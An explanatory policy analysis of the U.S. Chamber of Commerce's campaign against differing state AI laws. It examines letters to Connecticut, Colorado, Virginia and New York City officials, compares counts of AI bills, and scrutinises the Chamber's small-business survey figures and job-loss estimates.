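# The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's campaign against a patchwork of state AI laws

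## What does the Chamber mean by a patchwork of state AI laws?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is the largest business federation in the United States. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* page, its members range from small businesses and local chambers of commerce to industry associations and large corporations. It lobbies governments on their behalf, and its Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC) writes most of its letters and reports on artificial intelligence. Since 2023 the Chamber has argued that states are creating a "patchwork" of AI laws, meaning laws on the same subject that differ between states, so a firm active in several states must meet several sets of rules. It wants Congress to set one national standard instead. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the technology lobby group Chamber of Progress are separate organisations, though their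 names often come up in the same debates.

The Chamber wants preemption, which means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can preempt state law in part. A federal "floor" displaces weaker state rules but lets stronger ones stand, while a "ceiling" bars the stronger ones too. Until Congress acts, states are largely free to write their own laws, and they did so on AI. PYMNTS reported that an official of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which tracks bills for the legislatures, attributed the number of state proposals to the lack of a federal AI policy. The official compared it to data privacy, where many states had also legislated without a federal standard. In a letter to House committee leaders that it published on 27 November 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked for a single national privacy standard "with full preemption".

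### The 2023 commission and the open letter

In 2022 the Chamber set up a commission on AI led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat John Delaney and the Republican Mike Ferguson. The other commissioners came from companies such as IBM and Bank of America, from universities and from think tanks. Their report, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation* (2023), came out in March 2023 with a notice on the cover that it reflected only the commission's views. The Chamber's C_TEC nevertheless submitted it to a Senate subcommittee that May, in a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023).

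The commissioners said policymakers should first work out which existing laws apply to AI and enforce them, then legislate only where they find gaps. They wanted new rules to be stricter where the risk is higher, and laws to address what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. For low-risk uses, they preferred voluntary standards.

They went much further for high-risk uses in areas such as housing, education, employment and health care, where they wanted legal safeguards and disclosure requirements that a system must meet before public release. These requirements would apply to developers, who build or substantially change an AI system, and deployers, who use one in dealing with people. They favoured impact assessments, and notice and explanation for people affected by an automated system. They also warned that "a failure to regulate AI will harm the economy". A news report,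 *U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls for AI regulation*, described this as a departure from the group's usual anti-regulatory stance.

Much of that list later reappeared in state bills. Connecticut's SB 2 of 2025, for example, also combined notice to consumers with impact assessments for high-risk systems, according to *The State of State AI*, a survey for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025). So the Chamber's quarrel with the states must be partly about who should impose such duties, as well as whether they should exist.

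In an open letter to "State Leaders" on 29 November 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) and 64 state and local business groups expressed concern that a patchwork of state proposals would make compliance "complex and onerous", above all for small businesses, and would slow the benefits of AI. The groups ranged from the California Chamber to the Donalsonville Seminole County Chamber in Georgia. None was from Colorado, which passed the first broad state AI law the following spring.

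The signatories asked state leaders to study whether current law has gaps, starting with consumer protection laws, before pushing for new regulatory frameworks. They also asked states to look for ways to use AI in government and to support computer science education and digital skills training. This would give states a fairly modest role, promoting AI in schools, businesses and their own offices while the federal government takes the lead on a comprehensive framework. The signatories did not explain what a state should do if it finds a gap and Congress has still passed nothing, a problem that grew with each year Congress failed to act.

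The letter contained no count of bills and no example of two state laws in conflict. Many such examples would have been hard to find, since *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, the public bill tracker of the government-relations firm MultiState, puts the 2023 total at under 200 bills. In a summary of the letter a day later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) gave one example, the "sweeping" AI rules that California was considering under its privacy law. But that is an example of strict regulation in one state, and a patchwork requires at least two.

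### Different, strict or numerous

The Chamber's later writing blurs the term in the same way. In a November article, Crenshaw and Richards (2025), a senior vice president of C_TEC and its former policy director, used "patchwork" to cover complaints about conflicting laws, restrictive laws and the number of bills. These are separate complaints that call for different remedies.

The first complaint is that rules differ from state to state. Suppose a company with ten employees sells a chatbot that books appointments for dental clinics in three states. State A requires the chatbot to say at the start that it is a machine. State B requires this only if the patient asks. State C requires the announcement, a list of the data the system uses, and a way to opt out. The company can build three versions, or build State C's version and use it everywhere. But if State A and State C each prescribe different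 exact wording for the announcement, State C's version no longer complies in State A, and someone at the company has to read both statutes and check them again next year. A single national rule on notices would remove this problem, whether the rule was strict or mild.

Actual notice requirements vary in a similar way. Utah's AI Policy Act requires health professionals and others in regulated occupations to disclose generative AI at the start of an interaction, while other businesses must disclose it only when a consumer asks, according to the law firm Goodwin's survey *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). California requires companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. New Jersey's draft privacy rules would require companies to disclose the categories of data behind automated profiling, the types of decision involved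 and how to opt out, Gluck and colleagues found. The rules also change quickly. Maine required only disclosure in 2025 and then banned therapy chatbots in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* by Engine, a group that represents startups.

But states also copy each other. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* that New York's governor signed a safety law for the most powerful AI models on condition that it be amended to be nearly identical to California's, though they still expect divergence to continue. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found notable differences among the 14 companion-chatbot laws that states enacted in the first half of 2026, but also that most build on the California and New York laws of 2025. The complaint about differing rules is therefore fair for chatbots,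 but "fifty different sets of rules" would overstate the differences.

Crenshaw and Richards also argue that the most restrictive state effectively sets the rules for any business that operates nationwide. In a June 2025 coalition letter to Senate leaders, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business groups went further, arguing that products will be limited even in states that pass no AI law, because companies will build one national product to satisfy the states that do.

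This argument fits poorly with the complaint that state laws differ. A company that follows the strictest state's rules everywhere is following one set of rules, and its objection is that California or Colorado chose them. The argument also works only if meeting the strictest rules satisfies all the others, and the example of the dental company shows how that can fail.

The Chamber's objection to strict rules is separate from its objection to rules that differ between states. If all fifty states copied Colorado's 2024 law word for word, the patchwork would be gone, but the Chamber would probably still object, since the economic modelling in the same November 2025 article estimates the damage from applying Colorado's requirements across the whole country. That estimate covers the cost of a strict rule and leaves out the cost of variation.

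A large number of bills is weak evidence that state rules differ or that they are strict. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a technology trade association that opposes many of these bills, points out that legislators often borrow or mimic legislation from other states, so the count can rise with little added variety. Businesses and their trade associations still have to spend time and money tracking bills that might affect them.

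### How many bills are there?

The Chamber's counts of AI bills have risen. Richards (2024) reported over 500 for the year by 10 June 2024. Richards (2025) reported over a thousand by 6 June 2025, and the coalition letter repeated that figure three days later. By 18 November 2025 the count was over 1,100. These figures are not fully comparable, because the June 2025 totals cover "state and local" bills and the November total covers only state bills.

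None of these texts cites a source for its total. The coalition letter has footnotes for its claims about economic growth and small businesses, but none for the bill count. The Chamber does not appear to have published a list or tracker of the bills, so outsiders cannot check the totals bill by bill. The totals are at least plausible, since MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), last updated three days after the Chamber's November article, gives a total of 1,136 bills.

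Other organisations get very different numbers, mostly because they count different things. MultiState's definition of "AI-related" includes study committees, budget items, facial recognition and self-driving cars. The Vanderbilt AI Law Lab's database is similarly broad. It supplied the figures for *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a rebuttal of the patchwork argument written for the Consumer Federation of America. NCSL's private-sector count excludes bills on government's own use of AI, but covers Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands.

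The Future of Privacy Forum is much more selective. It counted only bills that could directly or indirectly affect how private companies develop or use AI. It left out bills that mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections and public education. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has the narrowest count, as it tracks only general rules for private organisations.

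| Count | Period | What it covers | Bills | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2024 | Anything related to AI | 635 | 99 |
| MultiState | 2025 | Anything related to AI | 1,208 | 145 |
| Vanderbilt, in Winters and Weiland | 2025, to 11 August | All AI bills active that year | 1,065 | 219 |
| NCSL, in Botero and Zweifel-Keegan | 2025 | Private-sector bills | 589 | not given |
| Future of Privacy Forum, in Gluck and colleagues | 2025, to October | Bills that could affect private AI development or use | 210 | about 9% |
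| IAPP, in Winters and Weiland | 2025, to July | General rules for private organisations | 56 | 6 |
| Goodwin | 2026, to mid-June | AI bills under consideration | over 1,500 | not given |

Even the term "private-sector bill" is imprecise. Gluck and colleagues sorted the 1,033 AI bills that NCSL had tracked in 2025 up to that point and judged that only about 30% would place obligations on industry.

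Legislative procedure also inflates the totals. In New York and several other states, legislators often introduce two matching bills to produce one law, and MultiState counts each New York pair as two introductions but one enactment. Many states also let bills carry over from one year to the next. CCIA's 2025 survey includes bills carried over from 2024, and Goodwin's figure is for bills "under consideration", which may not all be new in 2026.

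The bigger problem is that most bills never become law. On average, fewer than 15% of state bills on any subject do, according to MultiState. Winters and Weiland add that a thousand AI bills would be about 0.4% of the nearly 250,000 bills that legislatures consider in a year. A legislature that considers many AI bills also doesn't necessarily pass many. Across the five most common AI topics in 2025, New York considered 76 bills and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter, according to AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later*.

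Most of the laws that do pass require nothing of an ordinary business. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorts 144 new laws from that year: 27 contain no mandates, 22 bind only public bodies, and 67 deal with deepfakes, mostly by restricting their creation and distribution. The remaining 28 place specific mandates on private developers or deployers, and they amount to a little over 2% of the 1,208 bills introduced.

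States have introduced a record number of AI bills in 2026, more than 1,500, but enactments have fallen. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29.

Bill counts can also miss burdens on companies. One of the main complaints in the November 2025 article is about a ten-page rule on algorithms from California's privacy regulator, which no count of that year's bills included because it was a regulation. Counts of new bills also leave out laws from earlier years that are still in force. The burden of a new law also depends largely on what a company does. Of the 2025 laws that MultiState classed as narrow mandates on deployers, one concerned food delivery and one public utilities, so most firms could ignore both. But a company offering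 chatbots nationwide faced new laws in California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah.

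## What has the Chamber asked states and cities to do, and what happened?

The Chamber wants Congress to write a national standard, and it has mostly wanted states and cities to wait. Since 2024 it has urged legislatures to put off AI bills and governors to veto them. When Colorado passed a law anyway, the Chamber tried to narrow the rules for implementing it.

### Connecticut

On 30 April 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Matt Ritter, the speaker of Connecticut's House of Representatives, asking him not to take up Senate Bill 2 (SB 2) that term. The bill would have regulated AI systems used in important decisions about people. The Chamber argued that AI would bring large economic gains, that many small businesses feared the cost of complying with different state laws, and that existing laws already covered many uses of AI. Richards, who signed the letter, did not name any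 provision of SB 2 that the Chamber objected to, or any existing law that already did what the bill would do.

Governor Ned Lamont told reporters that he would veto the bill, and the House never brought it up, Richards wrote that June.

Legislators revived SB 2 in 2025, and the Senate passed it 32 to 4 on 14 May after narrowing it to try to win Lamont's support. Senators removed a reference to "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and is based on a protected trait such as race or age. They also exempted AI in health care. Lamont still opposed the bill, according to the Hartford Business Journal's *Group of small business owners sends letter to CT House Speaker*.

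That article was about a letter to Ritter from 18 small-business owners demanding a vote. They said small businesses cannot "afford legal teams to navigate a patchwork of confusing rules", and that SB 2 would give them "one clear framework". The Chamber had used the same worry to argue against the 2024 bill. Both positions can make sense, because a shop with customers mostly in Connecticut gains from a clear state law, while a company active in thirty states has one more law to follow. Eighteen owners can't speak for the state's more than 300,000 small businesses, but their letter shows that people who fear a patchwork don't always oppose state laws.

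The 2025 bill failed too. The Chamber's own letter to Lamont that May was about a privacy bill, SB 1356, which Crenshaw (2025) said would make Connecticut "an outlier".

In 2026 Connecticut finally passed a broad AI law, SB 5, by 131 to 17 in the House and 32 to 4 in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). Lamont signed it in late May. Employers must tell job applicants and employees when an automated process is a substantial factor in a decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the employer must explain the main reasons and let them correct their data. Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes that the employment provisions require no risk assessments and only the attorney general can enforce them. Other parts of the law cover AI companions, labels on synthetic content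 and whistleblowers at companies that build the most powerful models.

The Chamber does not appear to have published a letter on SB 5. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of online businesses, asked Lamont to veto the bill. CBIA, the state's business association, worked to narrow it while supporting its workforce provisions, according to CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026). The Chamber may have left the matter to these groups or lobbied in private.

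### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered "consequential decisions", which are decisions with a significant effect on a person's access to, or the cost of, education, work, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI system counted as high-risk if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in making one. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum (this Lamont is not the governor), set out the main duties:

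- Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.
- Developers had to give deployers documentation on a system's limits, training data and testing, and publish a summary of the high-risk systems they offered. They had to report to the attorney general within 90 days if they found that a system had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so.
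- Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and tell people when a system was helping to decide about them. After an adverse decision they had to give reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so individuals could not sue under it. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need a risk programme, impact assessments or a public statement about its systems if it used the system as the developer intended, did not train it on its own data, and passed on any impact assessment the developer had supplied. It still had to take reasonable care and give people notices, reasons and appeals.

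The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill on 7 May 2024, a day before its final passage. It first argued that legislators had rushed the bill without assessing its effects on businesses and consumers or working out where existing law fell short. It is fair to ask any legislature to do this work, and Colorado did set up a task force to review the policy, though only in a companion bill.

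The Chamber also argued that existing laws already cover many uses of AI. Rice and colleagues partly agreed. They wrote that most people accept that civil rights law applies to AI in theory, but that civil rights experts think the law has fallen far behind the technology. Since the Colorado definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, its sponsor may have meant to clarify existing protections rather than extend them. That would make the law partly redundant, as the Chamber suspected, but also less threatening to companies that already obeyed civil rights law.

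The Chamber next warned of harm to useful tools. The only specific application it mentioned in the letter was spam filtering, which the law excluded unless it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

The Chamber then warned that SB 24-205 could stop small businesses from using AI to compete with larger rivals, but it didn't mention the exemption for small deployers. Eli Wood, the founder of a Colorado software company, made a better version of this argument. He told legislators that a small firm could face penalties for bias that came from the open-source system it had built on. The exemption probably wouldn't have helped such a firm, because it covered only deployers, and a company that substantially modifies a system can count as a developer.

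Finally, the Chamber cited small businesses' fears of a patchwork of state AI, privacy and technology laws. But no other state yet had a comparable AI law for Colorado's to conflict with.

### From signature to repeal

Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024, but his signing statement, in Richards' words, "sounded more like a veto". He objected that the law departed from usual practice by "regulating the results of AI system usage, regardless of intent". Under such a rule, a lender could be liable for a scoring system that disadvantages older applicants even if nobody intended it. Polis also feared that state regulation across the country could stifle innovation, and hoped the law would further a national conversation.

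A month later Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised businesses they would revise the law. They conceded that a "state by state patchwork of regulation" poses challenges for a strong technology sector, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law*.

Revising the law took almost two years. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in a special session in August 2025 legislators failed to agree on a replacement and postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

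Before the law took effect, Crenshaw and Richards wrote that it imposed requirements related to alleged algorithmic discrimination "against forms of political expression". The statute doesn't support this description. Its list of protected grounds, which the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* reproduces, includes age, color, disability, sex and veteran status, but not political expression. The list ends with any "other classification protected under the laws of this state or federal law", so someone could try to bring in political views through another statute, but Crenshaw and Richards cited none. Their article would mislead readers about the law, which mainly concerned discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans and housing.

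Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) traces the repeal to several events. After the failed special session, Polis convened a group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts and technology companies to negotiate a new framework. In December 2025 a presidential executive order criticised state laws on algorithmic discrimination. Then a federal lawsuit challenged SB 24-205 on constitutional grounds. Elon Musk's AI company xAI filed it in April 2026, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). The suit led to a stay of enforcement because the group's proposal would probably replace the law. The stay did not decide the constitutional claims.

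Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the 2024 law never came into force. The new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026). Developers must still supply documentation, and deployers must still give notice. People who receive an adverse decision can still ask for an explanation, corrections and human review.

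### Bargaining over the new rules

The attorney general has to write rules for the new act before it takes effect, and the Chamber has commented at every stage. In July, it warned in its *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) that readers could interpret the act more broadly than any comparable law in the world. By October it was arguing over individual clauses. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it asked for, among other things, at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties, or failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines.

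The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes an example about a tenant who must pay a double security deposit. An automated system has used the tenant's rental history and credit score to give the tenant a score of 82 out of 100 for likely property damage. Suppose an employee of the landlord sees the score, then phones the tenant's last landlord, hears about two broken doors and sets the higher deposit.

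The act applies only if the score "materially influenced" the decision. The October draft rules, as Crenshaw describes them, presume that it did, because the score was about this tenant, the employee reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The landlord could rebut the presumption by showing that the employee independently reviewed substantial information, such as the call about the doors.

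Crenshaw objects that this "conflates correlation with causation". The statute requires the tool's output to affect the outcome, but a careful employee may reach the same result without it. A more accurate tool will agree with careful employees more often, so the presumption will apply to more of their decisions. The Chamber would drop the agreement test and consider whether the employee understood the subject, reviewed the evidence independently and had the power to reject the result.

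There is good reason for some presumption, though, because the tenant can't see how the employee reached the decision, while the landlord can keep a record of it. In July the Chamber had gone further, saying the test should be whether a human has the practical ability and authority to override a tool, not whether they routinely do so. A landlord whose staff approve every score without reviewing it could pass that test. The October proposal is better because it includes independent review, but the landlord should still have to prove that the review happened.

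The act requires disclosure of the "types, categories, and sources of personal data used". The October draft would require deployers to name specific sources, including data brokers, courts, schools and employers. It would also presume that a deployer knows where its vendors got their data. The Chamber wants categories such as "public records" or "consumer reporting agencies" to be enough. It argues that some deployers can't trace every source, and that naming sources could expose trade secrets and help fraudsters.

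Crenshaw also argues that the act wouldn't need to mention categories if companies had to name every source. But "categories" more naturally means kinds of data, such as rental history, and a tenant could want to know both the kind of data and where it came from. If the 82 is based on somebody else's eviction record, the tenant can't learn from "public records" which court or broker to contact. The Chamber's fallback, that the landlord name only the source that supplied the data to it directly, is more reasonable. The tenant would then have one company to start with, and the landlord wouldn't have to investigate its vendor's suppliers.

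The Chamber has had mixed results so far. The August draft offered two tests of material influence, and the choice between them would decide whether the act covers some of the most common recruiting tools, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). In its September *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber asked for the narrower test, under which an output must be a "substantial factor", and the October draft adopted it. The Chamber also asked, in July and again in September, for the rules to require categories of sources instead of names, but the October draft still required names.

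### Virginia, surveillance pricing and New York City

In a February 2025 letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, to veto HB 2094, a bill similar to Colorado's 2024 law. The letter was more specific than the earlier ones. Crenshaw, who signed it, wrote that the bill did not fit with the Virginia Human Rights Act and, unlike the state's privacy law, gave small businesses no explicit relief. Youngkin vetoed the bill.

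The Chamber got its veto in Colorado too, on a different bill, HB26-1210, which would have stopped companies from using people's personal data to set individual prices and wages. Richards (2026) told Polis in May that the definition of "surveillance data" was so broad that the bill could catch loyalty rewards and targeted discounts, and that letting individuals sue would encourage abusive litigation. Polis vetoed the bill on 2 June, saying it was too broad and could cover "innocuous" uses of technology (Miller, 2026, *Colorado governor vetoes surveillance pricing bills as other states enact bans*). The privacy group EPIC, which had testified for the bill, disputed this in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026), pointing to the bill's exemptions for a long list of discounts.

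In October 2026 the Chamber responded to ten AI proposals before the New York City Council. Tomkowitz (2026), a C_TEC senior director, warned in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* that a uniquely expansive city regime could create conflicting obligations for businesses that operate in several places. Tomkowitz also objected to a bill that would require outside validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system, and said it distinguished too little between high and low risks. Other objections concerned bills that would allow private lawsuits and pay bounties to whistleblowers. The Chamber supported emergency planning and protection for workers who report public safety concerns in good faith.

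Tomkowitz also suggested that the city might not need its bills because New York State had recently enacted the RAISE Act, which covers the most powerful AI models. Less than a year earlier, Crenshaw and Richards had complained that a New York bill on the governor's desk, probably the RAISE Act, "aims to hamper AI investment".

### Did the letters make a difference?

Connecticut dropped SB 2 in 2024, and governors vetoed HB 2094 and HB26-1210, all as the Chamber had asked. But many others wanted the same outcomes. The governor heard objections to SB 24-205 from the Chamber of Progress (2024), a separate technology group, and from some 200 business leaders after the signing. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce's *2024 End of Session Report* (2024) also lists the bill among those it opposed. With that many objectors, the outcome would probably have been the same without the Chamber's letter.

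The governors also had their own reasons. Polis's main legal complaint about SB 24-205, that it ignored intent, does not appear in the Chamber's letter. Polis had expressed scepticism about HB26-1210 before the veto, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado HB 26-1210 Prohibiting Surveillance Pricing and Wage Setting* (2026). TechNet, another technology group, had made much the same arguments about the bill's overbreadth and about litigation.

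The delay and repeal of SB 24-205 seem to have come more from local negotiators, the governor and federal pressure. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which is separate from the U.S. Chamber, said in its *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation* (2025) that it had sought a compromise with Rodriguez, consumer groups and labor representatives during the 2025 special session.

The Chamber most plausibly had influence on the narrower test in Colorado's draft rules, because it asked for a specific change and the next draft included it. But the department itself had written that test as one of two options. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries also pressed for changes, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

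### Would identical laws have satisfied the Chamber?

Rice and colleagues found that Colorado's 2024 law closely followed Connecticut's SB 2. The main difference they noted was Colorado's duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. The two were similar because Rodriguez had worked with Connecticut's sponsor, James Maroney. Both belonged to a group of legislators from dozens of states who had worked together since 2022 and planned to publish model bills, according to a statement they published through the IAPP. Axios' *Colorado's AI bill in national spotlight* (2024) reported that by August 2024 other states were looking to copy Colorado.

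The Chamber opposed all three bills, even though their similarity would have helped if its main worry was differences between states. A company that had built its compliance programme for Colorado could have reused most of it in Connecticut and Virginia. The Chamber never proposed in its letters that the states agree on a common text.

The Chamber would probably reply that it asks states in its letters to apply existing law first, so copying a flawed bill would spread the flaw. It could add that similar laws still differ in ways that cost money, and its September comments contain good examples. Colorado's August draft gave companies ten business days to answer a consumer's request for data, while California allows 45 calendar days. The Chamber also asked Colorado to presume compliance for companies that already meet California's rules or other recognised frameworks, which would directly reduce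 the cost of differing laws.

California and Colorado's rules on automated decisions both take effect on 1 January 2027, with "vastly different thresholds" for which systems they cover, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. But the Chamber seems to want states to match only when it means lighter rules. California requires risk assessments and Colorado has dropped them, and the Chamber has not asked Colorado to bring them back for the sake of uniformity.

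## Do the Chamber's cost figures for small businesses hold up?

The Chamber's argument about small businesses starts from fixed costs. Every company has to read a new law, decide whether it applies, write the notices and keep the records, which costs about the same whatever the company's size. Suppose it costs $10,000 a year. A shop with $500,000 in sales and a 6% profit margin earns $30,000, so it would lose a third of its profit. A chain with $50 million in sales and the same margin would lose 0.3%. If four more states pass laws that each require another $3,000 of work, the cost rises to $22,000, which is nearly three quarters of the shop's profit but still under 1% of the chain's.

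This argument holds only if the laws apply to the shop and the shop has to do the compliance work itself. A legislature can exempt small firms, as Colorado partly did in 2024. Many shops also buy their AI tools from software companies, which can do much of the work once and spread the cost over thousands of customers. A shop with customers in one state may not have to follow the other four laws at all. The argument is strongest for small firms that build AI products and sell them in many states.

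Those firms may also have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* describes the alternative as splitting the American market into separate releases, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) calls the complaint hollow because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have all coped with local regulation. But the federal government sets the main safety standards for cars and approves new drugs for the whole country, so these industries already have part of what the Chamber wants.

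### What small businesses told the Chamber

The Chamber's evidence about small businesses' views comes from an annual survey by Teneo Research. The 2025 survey ran from 6 to 26 June and covered 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 employees, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Empowering Small Business Report* (2025) gives as its headline finding that 65% of small businesses worry about a patchwork of state AI laws. CFO Dive reported that this was 14 points more than in 2024.

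The survey question covered more than AI laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2024) gives the wording from the year before. Owners could agree or disagree that they worried about higher compliance and litigation costs from "different state laws on privacy, AI, and technology" outside their home state. CFO Dive describes the 2025 question in nearly the same terms. An owner who worried only about privacy laws, which many states already had, would have agreed. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters give them, so a neutral question might have produced a lower number.

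The timing of the increase is odd. The share was 52% in 2023 and 51% in 2024, although Teneo did the 2024 survey just after Colorado passed its law. The share jumped a year later, while Congress was debating whether to block state AI laws. The sample also changed, from 1,100 businesses with extra respondents in eight states to 3,870 businesses. The jump is too large to be ordinary sampling error, but some of it could come from the new sample.

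Crenshaw and Richards also reported that a third of owners would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's and California's, and that another fifth would be less likely to use it at all. The 2024 survey described such laws as requiring disclosure to customers, risk assessments, explanations and human oversight, but did not mention exemptions for small firms. An owner with twelve employees may therefore have been reacting to duties that Colorado's law would not have imposed. The 2024 report stressed that only 30% of owners were "very well prepared" for these laws, but owners could also answer "fairly well," so not all of the other 70% were unprepared.

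In 2024, 25% of small businesses that didn't use AI cited legal or compliance concerns as a reason, up from 20% in 2023. Teneo put this question only to non-users, and 40% of small businesses said they used generative AI, so the 25% is roughly 15% of all small businesses. Non-users more often said that they didn't see how AI would help, or that they didn't know enough about it (31% each).

Owners' stated worries are good evidence that many expect state laws to cost them money, but weak evidence of how much, because few had ever complied with such a law. The worries still matter, since an owner who expects large legal costs may put off buying a tool even if those costs never arise.

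The share of small businesses using generative AI rose from 23% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and 58% in 2025. This growth doesn't show whether state laws harm small businesses, because Colorado's law and California's rules on automated decisions had not taken effect. Use might also have risen faster without the threat of regulation.

The state figures don't help much either. In Colorado, 76% of owners were worried, well above the national figure, yet 57% used AI, which is about average. The survey covered 3,870 businesses across fifty states and Washington, D.C., an average of about 75 each, so a state's figure could easily be ten points off.

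### From a 1% assumption to 713,000 jobs

The largest numbers in the Chamber's case come from its November 2025 article, in which Crenshaw and Richards extended a Colorado study to the whole country. Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) wrote that study, *Unintended Costs*, for the Common Sense Institute, a research group that promotes free enterprise. Both analyses used software from Regional Economic Models Incorporated (REMI), which simulates how a change in business costs, for example, affects prices, investment and jobs. The user sets the size of the initial change, and the results depend heavily on it.

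For companies that use AI, Young and colleagues assumed that Colorado's 2024 law would raise production costs by 1% in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. Their model then projected a 2030 loss of about 40,000 jobs, over $4 billion of gross domestic product (GDP) and nearly $7 billion of output. Health care accounted for over 13,300 of the lost jobs, real estate for over 11,000 and finance for nearly 10,000.

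Young and colleagues call the 1% "highly conservative". They chose it partly because they had little data and partly to show that even a small cost could do serious damage. But 1% of production costs is a lot. A hospital that spends $500 million a year in total would have to spend another $5 million because of the AI law, enough for about thirty compliance staff. The 1% is also meant to cover slower adoption of useful tools, which could cost more than paperwork, but the study doesn't measure that cost.

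The same study includes a much smaller estimate based on actual spending. Young and colleagues assumed that complying with the law in hiring, promotion and other personnel decisions would raise employers' spending on human-resources technology by 10%, or about $99 million across Colorado. They estimated a resulting loss of 1,480 jobs and $171 million of GDP in 2030. This estimate covers only personnel decisions, so it should be lower than one that also covers lending, housing and medicine. But it is 27 times lower, even though it applies to almost all industries. Young and colleagues write that "most job-related tasks are unaffected" by the law.

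The estimates for AI developers vary even more. They are based on research on the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which found that venture-capital deals fell by at least 17% and the amount raised per deal by about 40%. Applying the 17% to venture capital in Colorado gave a loss of 328 jobs by 2030, and applying the 40% gave 764. Applying the 40% to the technology sector's whole contribution to economic growth gave 30,359. But a 40% fall in venture funding doesn't mean that the whole sector's growth falls by 40%, since established companies have other sources of money.

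Crenshaw and Richards gave two national estimates. The first was that applying Colorado's requirements nationwide would slow small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17% and eliminate 92,000 jobs. They didn't explain where the 0.17% came from or how much investment it applied to. Suppose small businesses invest $100 billion a year in AI. Then 0.17% is $170 million, or less than $2,000 for each lost job. Even over five years, it would come to less than $10,000 a job, which seems far too little to eliminate 92,000 jobs. Somebody may have taken the 17% from the GDPR research, written it as 0.17 and later added a percent sign. With 17% instead, the reduction in investment would be about $185,000 a job, which is more believable.

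The second estimate is a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030. Crenshaw and Richards attributed its main input to the Common Sense Institute, which they said "projects a 1% decline in productivity" in Colorado because of the law. The institute made no such projection. Young and colleagues took the 1% from a Florida study, described it as an assumption, and said it meant missed growth rather than a decline. Longe (2025) wrote the Florida study, *The $38 Billion Mistake*, for the James Madison Institute, another free-market think tank. In its summary, the James Madison Institute wrote, "we assumed that businesses would become 1% less efficient". An assumption about Florida was thus reused as an illustration for Colorado and then as a projection for the United States, without anyone measuring the effect.

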